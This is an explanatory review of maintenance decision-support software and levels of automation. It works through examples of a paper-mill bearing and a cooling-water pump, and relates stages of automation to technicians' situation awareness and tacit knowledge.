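# Levels of automation in maintenance decision support and what people notice about machine behaviour

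## Maintenance decision aids and awareness of a machine

A maintenance decision aid is software that helps people keep machines in working order. It collects readings from sensors on a pump, an engine or a production line and checks them for signs of trouble. Many aids also name the likely fault, estimate how long the part will last and recommend a repair, and a few act on the equipment directly. Technicians, who diagnose and repair the machines, used to do this work with their eyes, ears, hands and some simple instruments, and in many plants they still do.

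Automating part of a maintenance task can change how much a technician notices and understands about the machine. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a framework that describes how much of each function a system performs. Researchers can use it to ask which kinds of automation reduce a technician's awareness. Few experiments have tested this in maintenance work. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, rail and process control, and it applies only partly to maintenance.

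### What triggers a repair

Reactive (or corrective) maintenance starts after something has broken. Scheduled (or preventive) maintenance follows the calendar or the hour counter, regardless of the machine's condition. Predictive maintenance uses measurements of that condition to forecast failure, so that the plant can make the repair beforehand. Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2023) explain in *State-of-the-art review and synthesis* that waiting for failure leads to expensive replacements and damage to neighbouring parts, while a fixed schedule leads to unnecessary repairs. Predictive maintenance is meant to avoid both problems, so its value depends on how good the prediction is.

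Most sites mix the three. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, IBM researchers Zhou and Patel (2026) studied records from 11 chillers, which supply cold water for cooling. One chiller's preventive work orders (documents that request and record a job) were spread fairly evenly across 2017, while its corrective ones clustered in summer, presumably because chillers work hardest then.

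Industry has practised predictive maintenance for decades, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, which draws on interviews with European firms and business associations between December 2024 and April 2025. AI lets firms find more complicated failure patterns in larger and more varied data. But the sensors and computing cost money, and a steel rolling mill that runs around the clock can justify the expense more easily than a textile firm whose spinning machines are cheap to repair.

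### One bearing, from vibration to work order

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a paper mill machine that makes kraftliner, the strong paper used for cardboard boxes. Much of the machine consists of drying cylinders that turn in bearings. Suppose the outer ring of one bearing begins to crack. The early steps below are based on the mill's monitoring system and the later ones on other systems, and the numbers are invented.

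Ma and colleagues list seven functions of a decision aid, taken from the industrial standard ISO 13374 and an extension of it. The first is data acquisition. An accelerometer, which measures vibration, sits on the bearing housing and sends its signal to a collection box that stores recordings.

Next comes data manipulation, which turns a recording into a few useful numbers. Each time a roller passes over the crack it produces a small shock, and the shocks repeat at a frequency that follows from the geometry of the bearing and the speed of the shaft:

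outer-ring frequency = (n/2) × f × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

Here n is the number of rollers, f the shaft speed in turns per second, d the diameter of a roller, D the diameter of the circle through the rollers' centres, and φ the angle at which the rollers press on the ring. For a crack in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus. With 20 rollers, 2 turns per second, a d/D of 0.1 and an angle of zero, an outer-ring crack produces 18 shocks per second (18 Hz) and an inner-ring crack produces 22 (22 Hz).

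The third function, state detection, compares such numbers with reference values, which is the simplest form of anomaly detection. At the mill, analysts set rules for each component, such as a limit on vibration at 18 Hz, and the system raises an alarm when a reading exceeds the limit. Other aids learn a pattern of normal operation from past data and flag departures from it.

Health assessment, or diagnosis, determines what is wrong and how bad it is. A peak at 18 Hz and none at 22 Hz points to a fault in the outer ring. Real symptoms overlap more than this. The OECD gives the example of rotating machinery, where imbalance, misalignment, poor lubrication and bearing defects produce only subtly different vibrations. Severity is even harder to judge, and the analysts whom Löwenmark and colleagues consulted said that improving severity assessment would help them most.

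The fifth function, prognostics assessment, estimates remaining useful life, which is how long a part can keep working before it fails or no longer does its job. If a bearing's severity indicator rose from 4 to 5 over the past month and the plant's limit is 7, a straight-line projection gives the bearing two more months. The crack may not grow at a steady rate, especially if the load on the cylinder changes. Better models learn the shape of the decline from past failures, but such failures are scarce because plants rarely run equipment until it breaks. A model that fits one machine may also predict poorly for another.

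The aid can generate advice from the estimate. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (Harbola, 2025) describes a system that converts bearing vibration data into text and uses Google's Gemini language model to write a recommendation with immediate actions, an inspection checklist, corrective measures, required parts and a timeline. Harbola tested the system on vibration datasets, so the results do not show how well a technician in a plant would do with it. For the drying cylinder, sensible advice might be to order a bearing now and fit it at the next planned stop. Whether that is right also depends on when the stop falls and how a sudden failure would affect production.

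Someone or something must then turn the recommendation into a work order. Zhou and Patel's agent, a language model that writes and runs its own analysis code, links alerts and anomalies to standard failure codes and proposes work orders. Zhou and Patel first had to create the 137 codes, because many existing orders had been written by hand, used jargon and were often incomplete. At the paper mill, a human analyst still investigates the alarm and writes the order.

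The seventh function is the human interface, through which people enter data and see the results of the other six. A technician may get the vibration spectrum, the diagnosis and the estimate on one screen, or only the words "replace bearing".

### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

The technician with only that one line may lack what psychologists call situation awareness. In a 1988 definition quoted in slides from SA Technologies, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described it as perceiving the elements in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting their status in the near future. These are the three levels of her model, and each builds on the one before. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand applies the idea to maintenance engineers, who need to understand the factors, conditions and systems that could affect the safety of their work, now and later.

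The project *AI-Human Collaboration for improved Situation Awareness in the maintenance domain* at Luleå University of Technology developed the idea further from 2016 to 2020. In a 2019 paper, its researchers Illankoon, Tretten and Kumar define abnormal machine behaviour as any departure from a machine's normal behaviour, such as an odd response to the controls, an unusual combination of alarms, or unexpected noise or heat. They match Endsley's level of perception to detecting such behaviour, comprehension to diagnosing it and projection to predicting where it will lead.

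The same three steps appear in the software. Ma and colleagues call anomaly detection, diagnosis and prognosis the "three pillars" of predictive maintenance.

| Level of situation awareness | The technician's task | Function of the decision aid | The drying-cylinder bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detect abnormal behaviour | State detection | Vibration at 18 Hz exceeds its limit |
| Comprehension | Diagnose the cause | Health assessment | The outer ring has a crack |
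| Projection | Predict what follows | Prognostics assessment | The bearing reaches its limit in about two months |

A decision aid performs the steps by which a technician would otherwise become aware of the machine's condition. The technician can therefore have a correct prediction without having perceived or understood anything that led to it. This may be harmless while the aid is right, but it matters when the prediction is wrong or the machine does something that the aid has no category for.

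The match is a limited analogy. Experienced people often recognise a fault all at once rather than in three separate steps. The Luleå project also lists seven things that maintenance staff need to be aware of, and the list extends to maintenance standards, the team and safe working. According to the project's description, people have lost situation awareness with the rise of intelligent systems. Its main methods were interviews, observation, focus groups and case studies, which can show how technicians work but are poorly suited to measuring such a loss.

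### The state of the machine and the state of the aid

The Luleå project aimed to explore how people stay aware of changes in the engineering system, meaning the equipment itself, and to improve their awareness of the intelligent maintenance system that monitors it. A technician needs to know the state of the equipment, such as whether the outer ring has a crack, but also which sensors feed the maintenance system, whether they work, how old the data are, what the system cannot detect and how it produces its advice.

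A faulty sensor can mislead people about the machine's condition. If the cable to the accelerometer works loose, the signal may contain bursts that exceed the vibration limit, and the screen shows a bearing alarm although the bearing is sound. The industry analysts whom Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed listed reducing false alarms from cable and sensor faults among their main wishes. A dead sensor can also hide a real fault by producing a low, steady reading that looks like a healthy machine.

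A wrong sensor reading can also make the aid report the wrong fault. Both bearing frequencies depend on the shaft speed. If the speed sensor on the drying cylinder reads 1.64 turns per second when the true figure is 2, the aid calculates that an inner-ring crack would appear at 18 Hz. An outer-ring crack actually appears at that frequency, so the aid reports it as an inner-ring crack.

Comparing sensors with each other helps to explain an unexpected reading, but it does not settle the cause. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) describes a method for gas turbines in which a program checks a sensor by using the readings of related sensors to calculate how probable each of its possible values is. If the actual reading is too improbable, the program marks the sensor as faulty. The paper notes that when a related sensor has failed, the calculation starts from a false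 value and the program marks a working sensor as faulty. The turbine itself may also have changed, in which case every sensor is accurate but the readings still differ from the program's predictions. A faulty sensor, a faulty related sensor and a changed turbine can all look alike on the screen.

Evidence from outside the suspect reading distinguishes a sensor fault from a machine fault. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) says that experienced power-plant operators look directly at related variables, notice that a reading cannot be right and so avoid a false trip, an unnecessary automatic shutdown. The paper gives this as the reason for its method but does not measure how often operators succeed. It describes plant operators rather than maintenance technicians, but a technician can make the same kind of check by swapping the sensor, or by going to the bearing to listen and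 feel for heat.

A technician can misread advice as a description of the machine even when every sensor works. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) presents an aid that recommends whether to use a gas-turbine part as it is, rework it or scrap it. (The paper's software links were accessed in May 2022, so the system is probably older than the publication year suggests.) Because an optimistic mistake could wreck a turbine, the aid picks the most serious option whose probability exceeds a threshold. In the paper's example, the threshold is 30% and the model gives 40% for use as is, 22% for rework and 38% for scrap, so the aid recommends scrap. On data from a turbine company, this rule cut the share of overly optimistic predictions from 8.0% to 5.0% but slightly reduced overall accuracy. An engineer who does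 not know the rule could easily take "scrap" to mean that the part is probably beyond repair.

A maintenance aid can record a fault that people fail to recognise, as happened before the helicopter accident described in *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The helicopter had a health and usage monitoring system, which records vibration in flight. On 27 December 2016 the system recorded a series of readings above the limit for a bearing in the tail rotor. During maintenance that night, an engineer downloaded the data and noticed an anomaly in the bearing energy of the tail rotor gearbox, but did not identify the readings above the limit.

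The next day the bearing failed. The pilot lost control of the helicopter's heading, and it landed heavily on a North Sea platform and stopped at the edge. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that none of the 11 people aboard was injured. In Endsley's terms, the engineer perceived part of the problem but did not understand what it meant. The data also reached maintenance staff only after a flight, and the trade publication AIN reports that investigators used the case to argue for real-time monitoring (*UK S-92 Accident Investigators Recommend Real-time HUMS*, 2018). One accident cannot show how common such misreadings are, but this one comes from maintenance itself, unlike most of the experimental evidence.

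### What aids do now and what people still do

Current aids are strongest at the first steps of the chain. Löwenmark and colleagues wrote in 2025 that monitoring systems in the process industry miss few faults but raise many false alarms, and that fewer than 20% of alarms are informative. Judging severity, predicting remaining useful life and deciding on maintenance still fall largely to human analysts. Their language-model assistant retrieves similar past cases to help with this work. The results are preliminary, and they acknowledge that the assistant cannot robustly predict how a fault will develop.

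The OECD describes Nowos, a battery-maintenance company whose AI classifies battery faults, advises engineers during repairs and supports self-repair functions in the batteries. However, the OECD calls the uptake of AI across European manufacturing modest and highly fragmented.

North American surveys from 2026 seem to show more enthusiasm for AI. MaintainX, which sells maintenance software, surveyed 2,234 maintenance and operations leaders and reports that 58% of teams use AI, for purposes including data analysis, root cause analysis and help during repairs. Reliamag's *Predictive Maintenance Adoption Rates* cites a client-sponsored ARC Advisory survey of 511 respondents, in which about 80% of maintenance time still went to traditional, non-predictive work. The two figures are compatible, since a team that uses AI to search old repair notes counts as a user even if its technicians' work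 is mostly unchanged.

Engineers may also want to make the final decision. The engineers Zhu and colleagues interviewed about turbine repair asked for suggestions they could revise before passing them on, and for explanations of how the system had reached those suggestions.

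## The four stages and ten levels, applied to a maintenance aid

An aid that lets engineers revise its suggestions, as the turbine engineers wanted, leaves them more of the work than an aid that issues the repair order itself. Both count as automation under the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, whose chapter *Automation* defines the term as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do. That definition covers both a thermostat and an unmanned plant. To compare aids, researchers also need to describe how much of the work each aid does, and which part.

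### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

The ten-level scale that much later work builds on comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of these vehicles from a distance. An operator might steer an arm directly, press a button to have a computer run a stored sequence that takes a nut off a bolt, or use one of many arrangements in between. Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that Sheridan and Verplank formed their levels by assigning five acts (getting, selecting, starting, approving and telling) to either the human or the computer.

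*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes a version of the scale, which Gawron (2019) reprints in *Automation in Aviation*. In plain words, the scale is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Nothing |
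| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks | Nothing, except whether to ask |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing before the action |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time | Whether to veto |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Whether to approve |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Whether to follow it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Which to choose |
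| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Which to choose |
| 1 | Offers no help | Everything |

The steps between levels differ in kind. From level 2 to level 4 the computer offers fewer and fewer options, but only the person acts. At level 5 the computer can act if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. If an aid proposes to stop a pump while the technician is at lunch, a level 5 aid leaves the pump running and a level 6 aid stops it. From level 7 upwards the person has no say beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told afterwards. Under the FAA's standard, designers should keep users informed of what a system is doing and let them override it, which levels 8 to 10 would hardly satisfy.

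Most of the scale in Parasuraman and colleagues' table, "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", describes choosing what to do, though the upper levels also include carrying out the choice. The scale does not cover who takes the measurements or who interprets them. A program that identifies a worn bearing but proposes no repair is therefore at level 1, the same level as a pump with no sensors.

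### What the framework adds

Parasuraman and colleagues restored the missing functions. In their framework, a system can automate information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation, each to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. They intended the framework to help designers decide what to automate and how far, based mainly on the consequences for human performance.

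A cooling-water pump can serve as an example (the pump and its numbers are invented). An electric motor turns the pump's shaft 24 times per second. The shaft runs in ball bearings, and the outer ring of one has begun to wear. An accelerometer and a temperature sensor sit on that bearing's housing. A second pump stands idle as a spare.

Information acquisition means collecting readings and bringing them to someone's attention. At a low level, a technician walks to the pump once a week with a handheld vibration meter and writes down the number. At a middle level, fixed sensors take a reading every ten minutes, and software sorts the readings by pump and date and highlights those outside their usual range, leaving the others on the screen. At a high level, the software also filters the readings, so the technician receives only those it classes as important. Aircraft have had this kind of automation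 for decades. *Automation*, a chapter in a guide to human factors in aircraft maintenance, describes built-in test equipment that checks components continuously or when a mechanic queries it.

Information analysis means inferring the machine's condition from its readings. At a low level, a program draws a trend line or calculates a vibration spectrum, and the technician interprets it. A more automated program might combine vibration and temperature into one health score. At a high level, the program reports that the outer ring is worn and that the bearing has about three weeks left. This stage includes both diagnosis and prognosis, which the ISO standard lists as separate functions. It therefore covers two of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, comprehension and projection. Because the stage combines them, a "high level of information analysis" can describe an aid that diagnoses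 well but makes no predictions.

Decision selection means choosing a response. For the worn bearing, the technician could grease it and keep running, slow the pump down, switch to the spare pump and replace the bearing now, or wait for the next planned stop. Sheridan and Verplank's scale applies directly. An aid at level 2 lists all four responses, one at level 3 might drop greasing and slowing down, and one at level 4 proposes only one. As with the drying cylinder, the best choice also depends on production, and on whether the storeroom has a replacement bearing.

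Action implementation means carrying out the response. A technician can stop the pump by switching off the motor and closing the valves by hand, press one button that starts an automatic stopping sequence, or leave even the button to the software. In maintenance, "the action" often covers two different jobs, protecting the machine and repairing it. Software can stop a motor, open a valve or issue a work order, but a person normally has to remove the old bearing and fit the new one, so an aid can be fully automatic in protecting a machine without doing any of the repair. Some repair steps do run automatically. In one example from the aircraft maintenance guide, a person sets the goal and a controller holds the temperature constant while composite material cures.

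### Why an aid has a profile

A system can automate all four functions, each at a different level, so its description in the framework, called its profile, lists a level for each function.

Suppose software at one plant diagnoses the pump's bearing and leaves the choice of repair to the technician. At another plant, the technician diagnoses the bearing by listening to it, then types "outer ring worn" into a planning program, which picks the repair date and orders the part. Both arrangements might rate as "medium" on a single scale of how much the computer does, but a profile that gives each stage its own level would show the difference between them. The technician who listened to the bearing has observed the machine's behaviour directly, while the one with the diagnostic software may know only the name of the fault.

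Ruscio and colleagues describe a two-step rating in which the rater chooses the stage to which the task belongs, then judges how far the system automates it. According to *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, a project in SESAR, the European air-traffic research programme, also applied the lesson of the 2000 framework. It considered different automation levels within each function to derive guidelines for choosing effective automation.

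The guide to aircraft maintenance uses a simpler scheme with four categories: fully manual, supervisory (a person sets the goals and a computer controls the details), fully automatic, and flexible (either the person or the computer can do the job). A scheme like this works for one function at a time, so anyone rating a whole maintenance aid has to choose which function to describe.

### Four aids for one pump

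On Monday morning the pump's overall vibration is 4.9 millimetres per second, up from 2.8 six weeks ago. The bearing housing has warmed from 58 °C to 71 °C, and the vibration spectrum has a peak at 86 Hz. For this bearing, with nine balls, a d/D of 0.2 and a contact angle of zero, the outer-ring formula gives (9/2) × 24 × 0.8 = 86.4 Hz, so the peak fits a worn outer ring.

Another peak appears at 48 Hz, twice the shaft speed. Such a peak often appears when the pump and motor shafts are slightly out of line, which also puts extra load on the bearings. In this example, the misalignment is wearing out the bearing. A technician who fits a new bearing without aligning the shafts will have to replace that one early too.

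The plant could have any of four aids. The words in the table are rough judgements, since the numbered scale covers only decision selection.

| Aid | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings aid | Medium: records, sorts and highlights | Low: draws trends and spectra | Level 1 | None |
| Diagnosis aid | High: also filters | High: names the fault | Level 1 | None |
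| Recommendation aid | High | High | Level 4: one repair | None |
| Shutdown aid | High | High | Level 7: acts, then informs | High for stopping the pump, none for the repair |

With the readings aid, the technician sees both trends and the full spectrum, with the unusual values highlighted. Everything the sensors measured is available, including the peak at 48 Hz, but anything they do not measure is missing. A technician who walked to the pump every week would also have heard it, smelled hot grease or noticed a leaking seal, but nobody has to make that walk any more. The technician must still recognise what the two peaks mean, judge how serious the wear is, choose a response and carry it out. An experienced vibration analyst may need ten minutes for this, while a newcomer may learn very little from the spectrum.

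The diagnosis aid replaces the spectrum with a line of text stating that the bearing has moderate outer-ring wear, with a probability of 85%. The diagnosis is correct, so the newcomer now knows what is wrong with the bearing, but the text omits the peak at 48 Hz, the rival explanations that make up the other 15%, and any hint about why the bearing is wearing. According to the maintenance guide, diagnostic equipment for aircraft electronics may lack programming for unusual or combined failures. Misalignment together with bearing wear is one such combination. The technician must still decide how urgent the job is and what to do about it. To check the diagnosis, the technician has to find the raw data in another program or go to the pump.

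The recommendation aid advises the technician to replace the bearing at Thursday's planned stop. The aid has diagnosed the fault, forecast that the bearing will last until Thursday and compared the possible responses, but the screen shows none of this. The technician cannot tell whether the aid rejected an immediate replacement because the bearing is in fair condition or because no spare part will arrive before Wednesday. The reason matters if the pump sounds worse on Tuesday. The technician has to accept or reject the advice, isolate the pump from its power supply, change the bearing and then test the pump. Accepting the advice takes a moment, but rejecting it with good reason requires redoing the diagnosis and the forecast.

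The aid's profile records which functions the software performs. A designer could print the diagnosis, the spectrum and the rejected options beneath the recommendation without changing the profile. What the technician sees also depends on the display, so two recommendation aids with identical profiles may leave technicians with very different knowledge of the pump.

The shutdown aid acts on its own. At ten past three on Tuesday night, the bearing deteriorates sharply, and the aid calculates that it could fail within hours. It stops the motor and sends a notice with the time, the pump's number and the words "bearing condition". When the technician arrives, the pump is no longer vibrating or making a noise and the bearing is cooling down, so the technician cannot observe the abnormal behaviour directly. The recorded data may still exist, but the notice does not include them.

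The plant has lost its cooling water, so the technician urgently needs to start the spare pump. The technician then has to find out whether the bearing was really failing or a loose sensor cable triggered the stop. After that, the technician still has to replace the bearing, find and correct the misalignment, and restart the original pump.

Small changes would move this aid up or down Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even if its sensors, diagnosis and stopping sequence stayed the same. If it asked for permission before stopping the pump, it would be at level 5. A 60-second countdown with a cancel button would put it at level 6. If it stopped the pump and recorded the reason only in a log that people had to check, it would be at level 8.

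### Degree of automation

Degree of automation, a later addition to the framework, combines stages and levels into one ordering so that researchers can say one system is more automated than another. All else equal, a higher level within a stage or a later stage counts as more automation. An aid with both higher levels and more automated stages therefore has a higher degree of automation.

The pump aids are easy to rank by level of automation. At each step down the table, from the readings aid to the shutdown aid, at least one entry increases and none decreases. The ranking doesn't show whether the step from readings to diagnosis is larger or smaller than the step from recommendation to shutdown.

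The added assumption is that a later stage means more automation. Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages follow the order in which people process information, and a profile can list them in that order without treating one as "more" than another. An automatic lubricator, for example, pushes grease into the pump's bearing every Monday, on a schedule the technician chose. It fully automates only that one small action. A diagnostic program takes readings that the technician has measured by hand and typed in, and returns the name of the fault. It fully automates the analysis but no other stage. The rule about stages ranks the lubricator as more automated because action implementation comes last. But the ranking looks reversed as a measure of how much understanding an aid takes over, because the technician with the lubricator still measures, interprets and decides, while the technician with the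 program no longer makes the diagnosis.

The assumption usually causes less trouble than this, because an aid that automates a late stage tends to automate the earlier ones as well. Software cannot recommend a repair without estimating the fault, even if it never displays the estimate.

Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by their overall level of automation. Many pumps could have a simple vibration switch, which cuts the power and lights a lamp when shaking exceeds a fixed limit. The switch does almost no analysis, but it decides and acts, so its levels are higher than the diagnosis aid's in the late stages. The aid's are higher in the early stages, because it analyses in detail but never acts. Ranking the two would require weighing diagnosis against an automatic stop, and there is no agreed way to do that.

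Where the ordering works, researchers can pool experiments from different industries and test whether performance after a failure gets worse as the degree of automation rises. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question how well the levels behind this ordering predict human performance and whether they help designers.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

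Endsley and the engineer David Kaber developed a different set of ten levels, which they tested in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Each level assigns four functions to the human, the computer or both: monitoring (scanning displays to perceive the state of the system), generating (formulating options), selecting (deciding on one option) and implementing (carrying it out).

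| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
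| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Like the 2000 framework, this taxonomy allows automation to vary between functions, but it divides the functions differently. It splits decision selection into generating options and choosing among them, and it has no separate column for analysis. As a result, seeing a spectrum and seeing a diagnosis both fall under "monitoring: both", although the difference is large for a technician.

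The taxonomy also includes only ten of the 81 possible ways to assign four functions with three options each. Of the pump aids, only the shutdown aid matches a level, supervisory control, and only for stopping the pump. The readings and diagnosis aids share monitoring with the human and leave everything else to the human, which matches no level. With the recommendation aid, the computer generates the option and the human selects and implements it. The closest level is "rigid system", but there the computer implements the option.

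The fit may be poor because Kaber and Endsley had in mind advanced manufacturing, remote operation, air traffic control and piloting, where people pursue several goals at once under time pressure. In such work a computer can often carry out the chosen action, whereas a person has to change a bearing. In their test, 30 university students eliminated coloured boxes moving across a screen. This was a control task of the same kind and did not involve diagnosing a faulty machine.

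Automation also does not increase steadily from one level to the next. Between levels 3 and 4, the computer takes on part of the generating but hands back part of the implementing. Between levels 7 and 8, it takes over the selecting, while the human regains a share in the generating. Comparing two levels therefore requires checking the columns to see which functions changed hands. In the experiment, performance depended more on which functions the computer took over than a simple count of levels would suggest. Help with implementing improved performance most in normal operation, while joint generation of options made it worse.

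Gawron describes a shorter, five-level scale that Endsley and Kiris used in 1995: no automation, decision support, consensual artificial intelligence, monitored artificial intelligence and full automation. In decision support, the system suggests and the human decides and acts. Consensual artificial intelligence acts with the human's agreement, and monitored artificial intelligence acts unless the human vetoes it. These three levels resemble levels 4, 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An experiment that compares all five levels therefore mostly varies the automation of decision selection and action, and provides less evidence about automated sensing or diagnosis.

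### When a diagnosis is also a recommendation

Some real maintenance aids do not fit neatly into the stages. The aircraft maintenance guide describes onboard maintenance systems that combine fault reports from many built-in tests, diagnose individual components, specify which ones the mechanic needs to remove, and verify that the replacements work.

A message telling the mechanic to remove a particular electronic unit could be the output of automated analysis, since it identifies the failed component, or equally a decision at level 4, since it proposes one action. If mechanics always exchange such a unit whole, the two readings barely differ, because once the mechanic knows the unit has failed, there is only one sensible thing to do. A worn bearing in the pump, however, leaves at least four possible responses, so "replace the bearing" includes a choice that "the bearing is worn" does not.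 The same kind of message can therefore belong to one stage on one machine and to two stages on another.

To classify such an aid, a researcher has to find out how the software produces the message. If the software attaches the word "remove" to every component that fails a test, it automates only the analysis. If it weighs the time before departure, the stock of spare units and the risk of flying with the fault, it also automates the decision. A mechanic may be unable to tell from the screen which of these the software does.

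Checking the replacement adds a further difficulty because it comes after the action. The system gathers and analyses new readings to establish whether the repair worked. A single profile for the whole job would combine the two rounds of readings and analysis, but an aid might be excellent at finding a failed component and offer no help in testing its replacement. A researcher would therefore do better to rate fault-finding and verification separately. The same applies to the pump, where someone still has to check after Thursday's repair that the peak at 86 Hz has gone, and may then notice that the 48 Hz peak remains.

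## How technicians come to know a machine, and how that knowledge is measured

The technician who restarts the cooling-water pump after Thursday's repair learns whether the 86 Hz peak has gone, and also how many seconds the motor takes to reach full speed, what temperature the new bearing settles at as it warms up, and the pitch at which the pipework hums. Nobody writes these details on the work order, but the technician will compare the pump with them the next time something seems odd.

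### Learning by working on the machine

Suppose that some months later the pump starts to crackle, as if gravel were passing through it. The technician has changed a bearing on this pump before and suspects the new one. But cavitation makes a similar noise. It happens when the pressure at the pump's inlet drops so low that the water forms vapour bubbles, which collapse inside the pump. To find out which it is, the technician partly closes the outlet valve. A slower flow loses less pressure on its way into the pump, so cavitation should fade, while a damaged bearing should go on crackling. The noise fades, so the technician checks the supply tank, finds it nearly empty and concludes that this pump cavitates when the tank runs low.

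The technician listened to the machine, acted on it, watched the response and corrected their mental model (their internal understanding of how the machine works). Listening alone would probably not have distinguished the two causes. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues describe this kind of understanding as a continuous effort to fit what people observe to what they expect.

Technicians can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. If a low tank is making a machine noisy and a technician changes a bearing on the day someone refills the tank, the noise will stop and the technician will blame the old bearing. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who come from rival traditions in the study of intuition, agreed in 2009 that skilled intuition develops only in a sufficiently regular environment. Maintenance is a mixed case. A loose bolt rattles at once, but a badly fitted bearing may fail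 months later on someone else's shift, so the person who fitted it never learns of the mistake.

Much of what technicians learn this way is tacit, meaning that they use it but cannot fully put it into words. A technician who can recognise a bad bearing by ear might be able to describe the sound only as "rough". The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people who use a tool skilfully treat it almost as part of the body. For example, a technician who presses a screwdriver against a bearing housing and puts an ear to the handle attends to the bearing and hardly notices the screwdriver.

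Tacit knowledge often concerns one particular machine. Illankoon, Tretten and Kumar (2018), in *Identifying Significance of Human Cognition in Future Maintenance Operations*, argue that networked sensors will let machines share data on types of failure, while intuition helps people learn the peculiarities of individual machines. Amadi-Echendu and Smidt (2015) write that people who work around an underground coal-cutting machine can often feel its condition without being able to explain how.

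Engineers can turn part of this knowledge into software. *Capturing symbolic expert knowledge for the development of industrial fault detection systems* (Young, West and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for turning experts' knowledge into diagnostic rules and applies it to boiler feed pumps from a British nuclear reactor. Rules drawn from interviews can contain only what the experts manage to say. Young and colleagues also propose deriving new rules automatically from historical data, which could find patterns nobody has put into words, if a sensor recorded them.

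### From explicit to implicit

In their 2019 paper, the Luleå researchers ordered seven accounts of how people understand abnormal machine behaviour, from explicit to implicit. Explicit knowledge is what people can state, and implicit knowledge is what they act on but cannot state. The table follows the same order, with invented examples from the pump.

| Account | How understanding comes about | Example | Cues it needs |
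|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed awareness | People and equipment each hold part of the picture and pass it on | An operator logs a noise at night, software stores the spectrum, and the technician combines the two in the morning | Logs, messages, displays, handovers |
| Three-level awareness | A person perceives, comprehends and projects | The technician reads 71 °C, attributes it to wear and estimates how long the bearing will last | Readings and observations that the person can name |
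| Sense-making | A person builds a plausible story around facts that do not fit | A second bearing fails early, and the technician connects this with pipework that contractors replaced in spring | A surprise, and the machine's history |
| Recognition-primed decision | A person recognises a typical case and takes the first action that should work | The technician hears the crackle, thinks of the tank and refills it | A familiar pattern |
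| Skilled intuition | Long experience tells a person that something is wrong | The technician thinks the pump "sounds off" and stays to watch it | Several faint sounds, smells or vibrations at once |
| Implicit learning and retrieval | A person absorbs a regularity without trying, and later uses it without recalling it | The technician opens this pump's valve more slowly than the spare's, without ever having decided to | Repeated contact with consistent behaviour |
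| Heuristics | A person applies a rule of thumb | "It was the bearing last time" | One or two facts that come easily to mind |

The researchers arrived at this order by reviewing literature. They compared the accounts with four pairs of opposites from psychology, including rational versus experiential thinking and analytic versus holistic thinking. Only explicit versus implicit thinking spread the accounts out. Under the other three pairs, they clustered at one end or did not fit at all. Nobody measured how explicit a technician's thinking was in each mode, and the researchers accept that the modes overlap. Distributed awareness also describes a group with its equipment, while the other six describe one person. The order therefore works better as a checklist of what a technician may be relying on than as a scale.

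According to the organisational theorist Karl Weick, people engaged in sense-making look for a plausible story rather than an accurate one. This helps diagnosis when a technician finds the story unsatisfying and looks for more information, but it is a drawback when a satisfying story ends the search. People who know the outcome tend to see the right story as obvious. Dekker and Lutzhöft made this point about the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran onto a sandbank off Massachusetts after its satellite positioning failed. Investigators could list signs that the crew should have noticed, but the crew did not know at the time which signs would matter.

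Klein developed the recognition-primed account from studies of fire commanders, who rarely compared options. Once commanders recognised the type of fire, they also knew which cues to watch, which goals were sensible, what to expect next and what action was usual. They then imagined carrying out that action to check that it would work. By this account, a technician who recognises a machine fault detects it, diagnoses it and predicts its course at the same time. The Luleå researchers conclude that the account fits experts who deal with familiar faults, since gathering more information does not by itself make a strange fault familiar.

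Skilled intuition and heuristics both produce a quick answer without reasons, and they feel the same to the person who has them. Skilled intuition draws on long experience in a field, while a heuristic is a general shortcut that anyone might use. A technician who says "it's the bearing" could be drawing on twenty years of listening to pumps or on the memory of last month's repair, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people often cannot tell which it was.

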